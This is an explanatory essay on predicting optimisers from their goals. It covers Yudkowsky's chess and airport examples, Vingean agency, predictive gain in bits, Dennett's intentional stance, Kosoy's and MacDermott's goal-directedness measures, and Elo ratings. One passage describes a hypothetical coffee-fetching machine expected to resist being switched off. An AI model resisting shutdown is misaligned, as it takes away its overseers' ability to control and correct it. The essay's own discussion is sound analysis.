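# When knowing that a system optimises does not help to predict the outcome

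## How an observer can predict the result without predicting the steps

In outcome-level prediction, an observer with limited knowledge and computing power uses a system's goal to forecast where the system will end up, without forecasting the steps it will take to get there. This suits optimisers, which are systems that tend to bring about outcomes that rank high in some ordering. A strong chess program is an optimiser because its games tend to end in wins for it, and a driver who tends to reach the address on the booking is one too. In action-level prediction, the observer instead works out the steps one at a time, for example by simulating the system. *Relative Abstracted Agency*, an essay on how one system models another, treats the two methods as regions of a single spectrum that runs from reliance on the target's goals to simulation of the target.

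The subject matters to the theory of agency because, on one family of views, a system has a goal when, or to the extent that, attributing the goal to it makes it easier to predict. Much of the appeal of these views comes from cases where an observer can predict well from the goal. In other cases, some of them ordinary, the goal is a poor guide to the outcome, such as a game between two equally strong players or a stranger's drive to a destination that nobody else knows. The implications of these cases depend on why prediction from the goal works in the successful ones.

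### The chess champion and the drive to the airport

Much of the discussion goes back to two examples by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a weaker grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. When he guesses either player's next move, he can only pick the one he himself thinks best, so believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change his forecast of any single move. But it does lead him to put more probability on a Kasparov win than on a draw or a win for Mr. G, and the game can prove that prediction wrong.

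In the second example, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but he is sure enough of the destination to get into the car. He would have predicted the same destination if the friend had lived in another part of town and taken different turns.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with the usual ways of predicting. An astronomer can start from the present positions of the planets and run a model forward. Sometimes a formula allows a shortcut. If a coin shows heads now and turns over once a minute, anyone can say what it will show in a hundred minutes without working through each turn. But the same formula also gives the face at any minute in between, such as minute 37. The passenger can predict the destination without knowing the starting point, but can't predict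 which turn will be taken at any junction on the way.

Predicting the result requires knowing some facts about the driver. Yudkowsky states the first three premises below and leaves the other two implicit in his examples.

1. The friend wants the passenger to make the flight.
2. The friend plans well enough to get there if he wants to.
3. The friend knows the city well enough.
4. Nobody of equal ability is working against him.
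5. The target is narrow enough to answer the question that the observer is asking.

The chess example shows why the fourth premise is needed. Mr. G resists Kasparov, wants to win just as much, and also plays far better than the observer. Knowing what each man wants gives no reason to favour either, so the forecast depends entirely on the belief that Kasparov is stronger.

As for the fifth, "at the airport" is enough to tell whether the passenger will catch the flight, but it doesn't help someone waiting at one particular entrance. "Kasparov wins" likewise covers an enormous number of final positions. Yudkowsky grants that this class is vague, but points out that the prediction is still informative, since a vast set of other positions would falsify it. It is of very little use to an observer who wants to know where the white king will end up.

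This kind of prediction also works for systems without minds. One commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* objected that there was nothing strange about the situation, because every control system produces it. With a thermostat set to 20 °C, he could predict the temperature of a room indefinitely, but not when the heating would switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He was right that the effect is common, and the premises are nearly the same for a thermostat. The observer knows the setting, the heater is powerful enough for the room, and nobody has left a window open in cold weather.

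### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A sceptic might suspect that the forecast of the result is just the forecasts of the moves added together. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, has a thought experiment that tells against this. The title refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Anyone who could predict exactly where a superhuman chess program would move could play as well as the program, simply by making the predicted moves. So an observer who is the weaker player must be unable to predict all the moves. (Abram Demski's "Vingean agency" is agency as it appears to an observer in this position.)

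The thought experiment uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in a 1997 chess match. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the observer assigns a probability to every legal move. These probabilities can be crude and still be well calibrated. For example, if there are 20 legal moves and the observer gives each one 5%, the probabilities are well calibrated because moves given 5% are played 5% of the time. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using the observer's probabilities for the current position. In any given position, the observer therefore has the same expectations about both players' next moves.

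The observer expects to lose the game to Deep Blue but to beat RandomBlue. The difference is clearest after a move that the observer had thought unlikely. If Deep Blue makes the move, the observer becomes more pessimistic, because Deep Blue chose it over every alternative, including the one that looked best to the observer, so it is presumably good. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the observer becomes more optimistic, because RandomBlue picked it at random and it is probably as bad as it looked.

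Suppose that ten times in a game, the observer sees two plausible moves, one of which loses the game, and can't tell which. The observer gives each move a 50% probability, whether the player is a strong program or RandomBlue. The strong program finds the sound move all ten times. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random using the observer's probabilities, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same (one half to the tenth power).

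Real observers can hold opposite expectations about the two games because they can't calculate what their beliefs about the moves imply about the result. The rules of chess are fully known, so a probability for every move in every position fixes a probability for every way the game can end. Calculating it means multiplying the probabilities along each line of play and adding up the results. An observer who could do this would have to hold the same beliefs about how both games end. With unlimited computing power, the observer would also compute Deep Blue's moves outright, and a RandomBlue using those predictions would play the same moves as Deep Blue. Arbital attributes the opposite expectations to a lack of logical omniscience, the ability to see at once everything that follows from what one already believes.

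The drive to the airport differs slightly because the passenger lacks a map, and no amount of calculation would make up for that. Even a perfect reasoner without a map could give each turn a probability of 50% and still expect to arrive, because it would expect the friend's turns to fit the streets, whatever their layout. If the driver tossed a coin at each junction, the reasoner would still give each turn 50% but would have no reason to expect the turns to lead to the airport.

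Another commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. A reply said that the odds at each bounce are enough to show that the ball will drain, whereas predicting that Kasparov will win also requires knowing that he is trying to win. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in the reference entry *Optimization* (last edited in May 2026). To predict where a ball will stop on a complicated mountain, an observer follows the local slope until the ball drops into a pit. Assuming that the ball will head for the bottom by the quickest route gives the wrong answer.

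The advantage also disappears in games that are too simple. Arbital notes that in a small, closed domain the observer may already know the best play. Two careful adults playing noughts and crosses will draw, and an observer who knows the game can predict this from the players' goals or by working through the moves.

### A city with 1,024 stopping places

Information theory gives a unit, the bit, for what the observer gains. Three definitions are needed.

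The entropy of a forecast measures how uncertain it is. If the forecast p gives outcome x the probability p(x), then

H(p) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among 1,024 equally likely places has an entropy of 10 bits, since ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining places, are enough to find the right one.

The baseline, q, is the set of probabilities that the observer would assign to the outcomes if no optimiser were at work.

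The predictive gain is the improvement that the observer expects from using p instead of q, when the score for a forecast is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened:

G = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two forecasts are identical.

In a simplified version of the airport story, the car turns left or right at each of ten junctions, and every sequence of turns ends in a different place, so there are 1,024 possible stopping places. If the turns were coin tosses, each place would have a probability of 1/1,024, which is the baseline. An observer who knows that the driver always reaches the airport can put probability 1 on that place, a gain of log₂(1,024) = 10 bits over the baseline.

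Suppose instead that the driver arrives 95% of the time, and that the observer spreads the remaining 5% evenly over the other 1,023 places. An arrival then improves the observer's score by about 9.93 bits over the baseline, and a failure worsens it by about 4.32 bits. The expected gain is 0.95 × 9.93 − 0.05 × 4.32, or about 9.2 bits. This is about 0.8 bits less than if the driver always arrived. About 0.3 of that comes from uncertainty about whether the car will arrive, and about 0.5 from not knowing where it is if it doesn't.

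In this city the gain equals the fall in entropy, from 10 bits to about 0.8, but only because the baseline is uniform. If the baseline instead gave the passenger a 10% chance of catching the flight, and knowledge of the driver raised it to 90%, the entropy would not change, because both are 90–10 splits. The gain would still be about 2.5 bits, because the observer would now expect the opposite result.

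The expected gain is also calculated from the observer's own forecast, so it assumes that the driver really does arrive 95% of the time. An overconfident observer gains less, but in this example the 95% forecast still beats the baseline on average as long as the driver arrives more than about 30% of the time. Below that, the observer would do better to ignore the driver's purpose.

How much an observer gains by assuming that a system has a purpose depends on the baseline prediction used for comparison, so a figure in bits means little unless the baseline is stated. For the pinball, a baseline that includes gravity and the slope of the table already predicts that the ball will end up in the hole, so assuming a purpose adds nothing. The baseline is harder to choose for Kasparov's game against Mr. G. If it removes the skill of both players and treats a win, a draw and a loss as equally likely,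 even complete certainty that Kasparov will win adds only log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, of information. If it leaves Mr. G at full strength and replaces Kasparov with a random mover whose chance of winning is, say, one in a million, the same certainty adds about 20 bits.

One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews attempts to quantify optimisation, thinks that choosing this default distribution is essentially the entire problem. Her example is a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. She doubts that anyone can say how unlikely a taco is in either place without first settling how hard it is to get. Another commenter worried that an observer who knew everything would be surprised by nothing, and so would find no optimisers. Someone replied that the measure concerns how surprising a result would be if no optimiser were present,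 which an observer can ask even while knowing that one is. This answers the second worry but leaves open how to find the right default distribution, and for most systems outside toy cities there may be several defensible ones.

### Scoring an outcome and scoring a forecast

Yudkowsky measures optimisation power in bits, and his measure is easy to confuse with predictive gain. He introduced it in the post *Optimization* (September 2008) and explained it at more length the next month in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It takes the fraction of possible outcomes that the optimiser ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, and converts that fraction to bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes gives a fraction of 2/8, which is 2 bits. Twenty bits corresponds to a fraction of about one in a million. If the outcomes are not equally likely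 to begin with, the measure uses their total baseline probability instead of counting them.

Optimisation power in this sense scores an outcome that has already happened, whereas predictive gain scores a forecast. Suppose the driver cares only about reaching the airport, so the other 1,023 places tie for last. Arriving there scores 10 bits, whether the driver was reliable or just lucky, and ending up anywhere else scores zero. The predictive gain is fixed before the car sets off and depends on how far the observer could count on the driver.

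*Towards Measures of Optimisation* brings the two measures closer together by defining the optimisation power of an action as the average optimisation power of the outcomes it might lead to. For the driver who arrives 95% of the time, that average is 9.5 bits and the predictive gain is 9.2 bits. The 0.3-bit difference comes from the observer's uncertainty about whether the car will arrive, which lowers a forecast's score but does not affect Yudkowsky's measure.

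An observer can attribute a lot of optimisation to a system without being able to predict its results any better. *Measuring Optimization Power* considers a random-looking string produced by flipping a coin 30 times. If a mind had wanted exactly that string, the result would represent 30 bits of optimisation, but anyone can invent such a mind after seeing the string, without having forecast anything. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to ask whether describing what the mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of later events. If it does not, there is "no predictive benefit" in treating the system as an optimiser.

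A commenter under the same post pointed out a problem with using the measure as evidence. Suppose that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The observer has to compare how probable the outcome is with an optimiser and without one, and the measure gives only the second probability. Predictive gain includes both, so it is more useful to an observer who is trying to predict the outcome.

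### Which premise each failure removes

The airport forecast can fail in four ways, one of which is that someone as capable as the friend works against the friend. Suppose the car has a second set of controls, operated by someone who drives equally well but wants the passenger to miss the flight. An observer may know both drivers' goals and skill levels and still be unable to predict where the car will stop. Similarly, knowing that two evenly matched chess players both want to win doesn't help the observer predict which of them will.

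If the driver is a stranger who is equally likely to want to go to any of the 1,024 places, the premise that the observer knows what the driver wants is false. Even if the driver reaches the chosen place every time, the observer's forecast is identical to the baseline.

The forecast that the driver will get the passenger to the terminal assumes that he plans well enough and knows the city. With a weak optimiser, at least one of these assumptions fails. The forecast can also fail with a satisficer, a system that accepts any outcome above some threshold instead of seeking the best. A satisficing driver may have all the skill he needs but stop using it once the result is good enough, so he may let the passenger out a twenty-minute walk from the terminal.

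In the last case where prediction fails, the driver is skilled, nobody opposes him, and the observer knows exactly what he wants, but his target is too broad. He wants any petrol station, and 512 of the 1,024 places have one. Being certain that he will succeed gives the observer only 1 bit of information. An observer who needs to know which petrol station he will reach still has 512 possibilities.

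## Tests that attribute a goal when it makes prediction cheaper

The airport passenger gets a good forecast with almost no work. Several philosophers and AI researchers define goals and agency in terms of this advantage. Under their definitions, a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it gives an observer better predictions with the same computation, or equally good ones with less. The definitions differ in what the observer has to predict, what the goal-based forecast has to outperform, and whether the amount of computation matters at all.

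### The intentional stance

Most of these tests derive from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. In "True Believers" (1981), he distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes it will do what its designer meant it to do, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

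Dennett gives an example similar to the drive to the airport. A Martian who can calculate the path of every particle competes with a human to predict what will happen. Both overhear a woman on the phone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour and has been asked to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the driveway and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after a vast calculation, and doesn't understand how the human made it with so little information.

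The Martians can evidently make predictions without attributing goals, but Dennett denies that this makes goals unreal. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares and predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. Countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not notice this would have missed something real about the stockbroker, however good their predictions were.

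"Real Patterns" (1991) puts this in terms of compression. A pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than a bit-by-bit listing. The description may contain errors, so an observer can accept less accuracy in exchange for a shorter description. Two observers can choose different trade-offs without either being wrong.

Later writers have drawn both a weaker and a stronger claim from Dennett. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the weaker one, that an observer is justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) attributes to him the stronger one, roughly that whether a system is a goal-directed agent has no observer-independent answer. According to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, the reinforcement-learning researcher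 Rich Sutton uses Dennett in much the same way and places the goal in the relationship between observer and system. Dennett's stockbroker example fits the weaker claim better, because the broker's different finger movements are interchangeable whether or not anyone notices.

A goal-based description and a mechanical one can both be true of the same system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats them as two accounts of the same observable behaviour, the first in terms of norms and beliefs and the second in terms of the system's internal state. A test based on how much effort prediction takes adds a reason to prefer one account in a given case.

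### Optimisation as a viewpoint

In the May 2026 wording of *Optimization*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to outcomes, calling optimisation a viewpoint that people take on a process when they can easily predict properties of its outcome by supposing that something has forced it towards a target. They predict only "properties" of the outcome, such as who won a contest.

The ball on the mountain comes from the same entry, where Yudkowsky contrasts it with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to show why the word "easy" matters. Stockfish counts as more of an optimiser because "Stockfish will win" is an easy forecast to make and an accurate one, whereas the equally easy forecast that the ball will take the fastest way to the bottom is wrong. The difference isn't that Stockfish's workings are hidden, since someone with its code and enough time could in principle know it in even more detail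 than the ball, whose path depends on physical noise.

The entry also describes optimisers without mentioning a viewpoint, as systems that bring about otherwise improbable states by searching for actions and plans that they predict will hit a small target. Stockfish fits both descriptions. Natural selection, which Yudkowsky also counts as an optimiser, fits the viewpoint better than the description in terms of plans, because it searches among genetic variants without foreseeing anything. Conversely, a program might search hard for a target that no observer knows about, and then the viewpoint would not improve anyone's forecast.

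### Alice, Bob and Vingean agency

Demski's concept of Vingean agency, which he set out in August 2022, includes the observer's limitations. Bob, the observer, believes that Alice, the agent, knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may not share her goals, but he expects her actions to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can't predict what she will do, so he can narrow his expectations further only by working out which results are good or bad for her.

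Standard theories describe an agent by both its probabilities and its utilities, but Bob can describe Alice almost entirely by her utilities, with little need for a separate account of her beliefs. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left. He could also describe this as a belief of Alice's, but because he thinks she knows better about everything, his estimate of her beliefs always matches his own on average.

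One reader tested this with an example in which Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. Bob knows that Alice believes time and space are relative, but he has no idea what that means, so he should keep predicting physical events with Newton's laws. Demski replied that Bob can accept the claim on Alice's authority and still use the physics he understands. Demski conceded that the case is harder if Alice keeps covering a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob cannot even divide into equations. Bob seems to need a special rule about Alice's habits to predict this, because his beliefs about how to reach her goal would not lead him to expect it.

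Demski places such cases on a spectrum. At one end Alice knows everything Bob knows and more, and at the other her behaviour is so simple that he can predict all of it. In between, each knows some things the other doesn't. If Bob learns more about the world, or gets better at working out what follows from his beliefs, Alice's Vingean agency shrinks and eventually vanishes, although she has not changed. One of Demski's examples is the ants in his kitchen. He understands how they find his food, so from his usual perspective they have very little Vingean agency. Most of the time, though, he saves effort by ignoring what he understands and assuming that the ants will find the food.

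It matters to Demski that the predictive advantage of treating something as an agent vanishes once all its choices are known, because the best-developed mathematics of agency assumes that knowledge. The representation theorems of decision theory, such as those of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, start from all the choices an agent would make, including choices it will never face, and derive beliefs and preferences from them. Someone who already has the full list of choices has nothing left to predict, so the theorems can show how to redescribe the agent but not what was gained by treating it as one.

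Another reader saw no problem, arguing that anyone with enough computing power could predict a helium balloon's rise from the motion of each molecule, yet nobody concludes that density is a defective concept. Demski answered that expected utility theory makes no empirical predictions by itself and has no built-in connection to optimisation. He compared this to studying thermodynamics without any notion of uncertainty, where the theory covers all the atoms but cannot connect them to temperature.

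### Comparing predictors on a budget

Writing the criterion out with an explicit budget shows that Demski and his critic were partly talking about different quantities. Fix a question, such as where the car will stop, and score forecasts by the same logarithmic rule as before. Let G be the set of goal-based predictors, which take a goal and assume that the system will pursue it. Let R be the set of rivals, which includes simulations, physical laws and records of past behaviour. Write s(m) for the expected score of predictor m. For an observer who can spend at most c on computation, the advantage of attributing a goal is

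A(c) = max{s(m) : m in G, cost(m) ≤ c} − max{s(m) : m in R, cost(m) ≤ c}.

This is the equal-cost version, and its answer is in bits. The equal-accuracy version fixes a score a and asks how much cheaper the goal makes it to reach that score:

B(a) = min{cost(m) : m in R, s(m) ≥ a} − min{cost(m) : m in G, s(m) ≥ a}.

Suppose a driver in the city with 1,024 stopping places always reaches the airport, and predicting "the airport" takes 1 unit of computation. This prediction scores 0, the highest possible score. Simulating the driver junction by junction also scores 0 but takes 1,000 units. Without the goal or enough computation for the simulation, an observer can do no better than spread the probability evenly, which scores −10. The goal therefore gives an observer limited to 100 units an advantage of 10 bits, but gives no advantage to one who can use 1,000. Under both limits, predicting from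 the goal takes 999 fewer units than the simulation for the same perfect score.

Demski's vanishing agency corresponds to A falling from 10 to zero. The balloon argument supports B, as does Demski's remark about saving effort with ants. Yudkowsky's Stockfish example also depends on B, because he still calls Stockfish an optimiser while granting that someone could know it completely. An observer with computation to spare has less reason to care about saving 999 units, but would still save them.

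If the driver reaches the airport only 95% of the time, the goal-based forecast has an expected score of about −0.8, because the observer can't tell which trips will go wrong. A full simulation still scores 0 if it can tell. The rich observer then does about 0.8 bits worse by using the goal instead of the simulation, so A is negative. B is still 999 units for an observer who accepts a score of −0.8, but no goal-based predictor of this kind can reach 0, however much computation it uses.

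Predictive gain compares the goal-based forecast with a single rival, the baseline that assumes no optimiser. If the observer can compute that baseline, A cannot exceed the predictive gain, because the best rival the observer can compute does at least as well as the baseline and may do much better. Suppose a taxi has taken the same passenger to the same airport every Monday for a year. The forecast "it will end up where it did last week" takes as little effort as any forecast based on the driver's goal and is just as accurate. Both A and B are then about zero, although the driver plainly has a goal.

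The difference appears when circumstances change. If the airline moves the flight to the city's other airport, a forecast based on the goal will still be right, but one based on the record will give the wrong destination. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* says that for a goal-directed agent, there is some goal that lets an observer predict the agent's behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve it. Its example is a machine that fetches coffee. If someone tries to turn the machine off for the first time, an observer who knows the goal would expect it to resist, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The observer has to work out more here than in the airport forecast, where the passenger can't tell which behaviour would best get the car to the terminal, only that the driver probably can.

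The criterion also leaves open whether a goal will keep predicting well in new circumstances. In the discussion under an essay by jbkjr (2021), *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah granted that being reliably predictable from goals might be what people mean by agency. But he asked why a system that had been predictable in this way should remain so in situations unlike any observed before. He was concerned with arguments about catastrophic AI behaviour, which involve forecasts about such situations. jbkjr answered that one could require the goal-based model to keep working in new settings, and that its success there would depend on further assumptions about how the system works inside, and Shah agreed. On this view, A and B describe how well a goal predicts over some range of situations, and someone who wants to extend the range has to give a reason.

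### Charging for the goal

A test that attributes a goal when doing so makes prediction easier is uninformative if the observer can invent any goal without penalty. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, notes that any policy (a complete rule for how a system acts after any history) is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy, whatever the system believes about the world. Armstrong and Mindermann have used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function, but Kosoy argues that it can.

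One common remedy is to restrict what the goal may be about. MacDermott and colleagues can, for example, allow preferences over where the mouse ends up but not over its movements. The other is to penalise goals for their length, so that a goal as long as the policy it explains gives no advantage. Kosoy's definition does this and also penalises computation.

It appears to be the definition that a commenter had in mind when linking Demski's spectrum to a theory of agency in which the cost of computational resources matters. In its cost-dependent form, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g is greater than zero, when there are a prior ζ (the beliefs about the environment) and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

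if E[U | ζ, π′] ≥ E[U | ζ, π], then C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

The condition before the comma picks out the policies that do at least as well as π on U, given the beliefs ζ. C is a measure of complexity. D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a default prior ζ₀, which favours environments that are simple to describe and take little computation to run, and the beliefs attributed to the system. So the complexity of every policy that does at least as well must exceed the sum of the goal's complexity and this divergence by at least g. If the goal's complexity is 50 units, the divergence is 150 and the simplest such policy has a complexity of 1,000, the score for that pair of goal and beliefs is 800. If the goal is "do exactly what π does", it is about as complex as π, and the score is about zero.

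C is a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of a program, the time and memory needed to construct a policy from it, and the time and memory the policy needs to run. Kosoy takes the logarithm of the times before adding them. If each doubling of time adds one unit to C, a search through a million candidates adds about 20 units, as much as writing a 20-bit answer into the program.

The prices are there because length alone gives a strange result for chess. "Play the best move for winning under these rules" is a complete description of a perfect player, and it is hardly longer than the goal and the rules. If only length counted, perfect play would therefore be no more complex than wanting to win. It becomes expensive when the player has to pay for searching the possible lines of play. Kosoy later found that a version without computational prices also works, provided that the default prior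 is Solomonoff's, which covers every computable environment and which no program can compute. Xu and Rivera give a simplified formula of that kind:

g(π) = sup over u and M of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ].

Here K is the length of the shortest program, u is a utility function, M is the reference machine that fixes the prior, and the minimum runs over policies that do at least as well as π. A policy chosen at random scores near zero, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent, has an infinite score.

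The commenter drew the connection to Demski from the amount of computing power that prediction takes. A system may look like an agent to an observer who is short of computing power but not to one who has plenty, and Vingean agency belongs to the first case. The definition also gives Bob a reason to keep track of Alice's beliefs. Even if she is far cleverer than he is, he may have seen evidence that, as far as he knows, she hasn't seen, and he can then predict a specific way in which her beliefs differ from his.

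Kosoy's measure is closer to B than to A, but it uses the length of the program needed to specify a policy rather than the accuracy of a forecast. It compares the length of the goal's description with that of the shortest program that achieves the goal equally well, which need not be the system's own policy. A complicated machine that plays no better than a short program therefore does not score higher for being hard to simulate.

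### Agents and devices

"Agents and Devices", a 2018 paper by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, is an earlier attempt to turn Dennett's stance into a calculation. An observer sees a sequence of inputs and actions and compares two families of explanation. In one, the system is an agent that takes the best action for some utility function, except when it occasionally acts at random. In the other, it is a device that maps inputs to outputs according to some program.

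As Xu and Rivera set out the method, the observer averages the probability of the observed actions over all the utility functions, weighting each by a prior that can favour those with short descriptions. Call the result M_agent. The same average over devices gives M_device. If agent and device were equally likely to begin with,

P(agent | data) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

If the agent family gives the observed actions a probability of 1 in 32 and the device family 1 in 512, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability of an agent is about 94%. The base-2 logarithm of those odds is 4 bits, which corresponds to A in the budgeted criterion, with a broad family of devices as the alternatives. Comparing against these devices makes the test harder to pass than comparing against chance. A thermostat does much better than chance at keeping a room at 20 °C, but "turn the heating on below 20 and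 off above" is a very short device program, so the device explanation may well be more probable. Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small grid worlds.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues developed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure that compares the goal with pure chance. In their first example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves towards it or away from it.

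To predict the mouse from the goal of getting cheese, the observer needs a model of how a cheese-seeking mouse behaves. MEG uses a whole set of models, one for each level of success that a mouse could achieve. Each model is as random as it can be while still achieving its level, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and the degree of competence. The observer picks the model that best predicts what the mouse does and compares it with a forecast that treats every option as equally likely. For a policy π and utility function U,

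MEG(π) = max over π* in Π of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ].

Π is the set of models for U. The sum runs over the system's decisions. D is the option that the system takes, Pa is the information it has when it decides, and n is the number of options. The expectation is over what the system actually does under π. The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

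If a mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The model's expected log score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A 50/50 forecast scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is the mouse's MEG, about 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the best model scores 0 and MEG is ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, or 1 bit.

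MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score. A negative multiplier turns liking cheese into disliking it, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 0.69. They accept this, arguing that such consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and note that a minus sign would distinguish the two. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its decisions can't affect.

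In the city with 1,024 stopping places, MEG is 1 bit at each of ten junctions for the driver who always arrives. The total of 10 bits equals the observer's predictive gain for the destination, but only because nothing comes between the last turn and the result. If the mouse's cheese is behind a hatch that jams half the time, the mouse still heads for it every time, so MEG remains 1 bit. But the mouse gets the cheese on 50% of trials, against 25% for a mouse that moves at random, and knowing its goal improves the forecast of the result by only about 0.21 bits. If the hatch opens once in a hundred trials, the improvement falls to about 0.003 bits, while MEG stays at 1 bit. MEG measures how well the goal predicts what the system does, and what the system achieves affects MEG only through the utility function.

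MEG also doesn't account for the computation that a prediction requires. To construct the models, the observer has to work backwards from the end of the task and calculate the value of each option in each state. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for this but warn that it may be intractable for large problems. In chess, the observer would have to know how good every legal move is. Demski's Bob can't do this calculation, and if he could, Alice would no longer have Vingean agency for him. Her MEG would stay the same, because MEG compares the goal-based prediction only with chance, not with a better simulation of Alice. For the same reason, a thermostat can get the maximum score however simple its program is.

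The score depends on the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help separate true goals from spurious ones that merely fit the behaviour in one setting, which is close to what Shah asked for.

### Cheaper measures, and measures without an observer

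Measuring a goal is also difficult in practice, and Xu and Rivera tried to make it easier. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by drawing a reward function at random and solving for a near-optimal policy, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% probability of having come from a reward function, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

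Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions each, solved half of them and gave the other half random policies. The most informative single feature was whether a policy stayed in one state for ever, which the solved policies did less often. A later test suggests how far this simple clue can mislead. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to drive a simulated taxi and scrambled 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers still rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals.

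Some newer proposals look for signs of a goal in the system itself, rather than measuring how much effort an observer saves by assuming one. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) draw on neuroscience to propose information-theoretic measures of five features of intentional action: conflict level, cognitive control, memory, endogeny (roughly, how far the action originates within the agent) and the complexity of its pattern. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about goals. A preprint, *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, ranks systems by how much their way of transforming inputs changes over time, with memoryless systems that map inputs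 straight to outputs at the bottom.

None of these three tests depends on whether attributing a goal makes prediction easier, so a driver whose destination nobody knows could pass all of them.

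## Evenly matched opponents

*Belief in Intelligence* predicts that Kasparov will beat Mr. G because Kasparov is the stronger player. If Mr. G were just as good, their skill would give no reason to favour either player, just as their shared wish to win already gives none.

### What a rating difference predicts

Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the 1970s, players gain points when they do better than their ratings predict and lose points when they do worse. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If Δ is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

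expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

Leaving draws aside for the moment, the expected score is the probability of winning. The odds of winning are then

10^(player's rating/400) : 10^(opponent's rating/400).

An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. If both players gain 400 points, the two factors of ten cancel and the forecast stays the same. The formula gives 50% for a game between two equally rated players, whether they are beginners or world champions.

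The predictive gain over a coin toss is 1 bit minus the entropy of the forecast. It is zero when the players are equal. A 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning and a gain of about 0.20 bits, and a 400-point lead gives 91% and about 0.56 bits. No lead can give more than 1 bit, because there are only two results. Small leads add very little, because the gain near 50% grows roughly with the square of the distance from 50%. A 50-point lead gives only about 0.015 bits, less than a tenth of the gain from a 200-point lead. These figures assume that the players do not react to the forecast, though they would in a guessing game such as matching pennies.

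### Why an expected score is not a chance of winning

When draws are possible, the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. A score of 0.76 could mean 76% wins and 24% losses, or 52% wins, 48% draws and no losses. The ambiguity is worse between equal opponents, because an expected score of 0.5 fits both a pair who never draw, whose games are as uncertain as a coin toss, and a pair who always draw, whose games are completely predictable.

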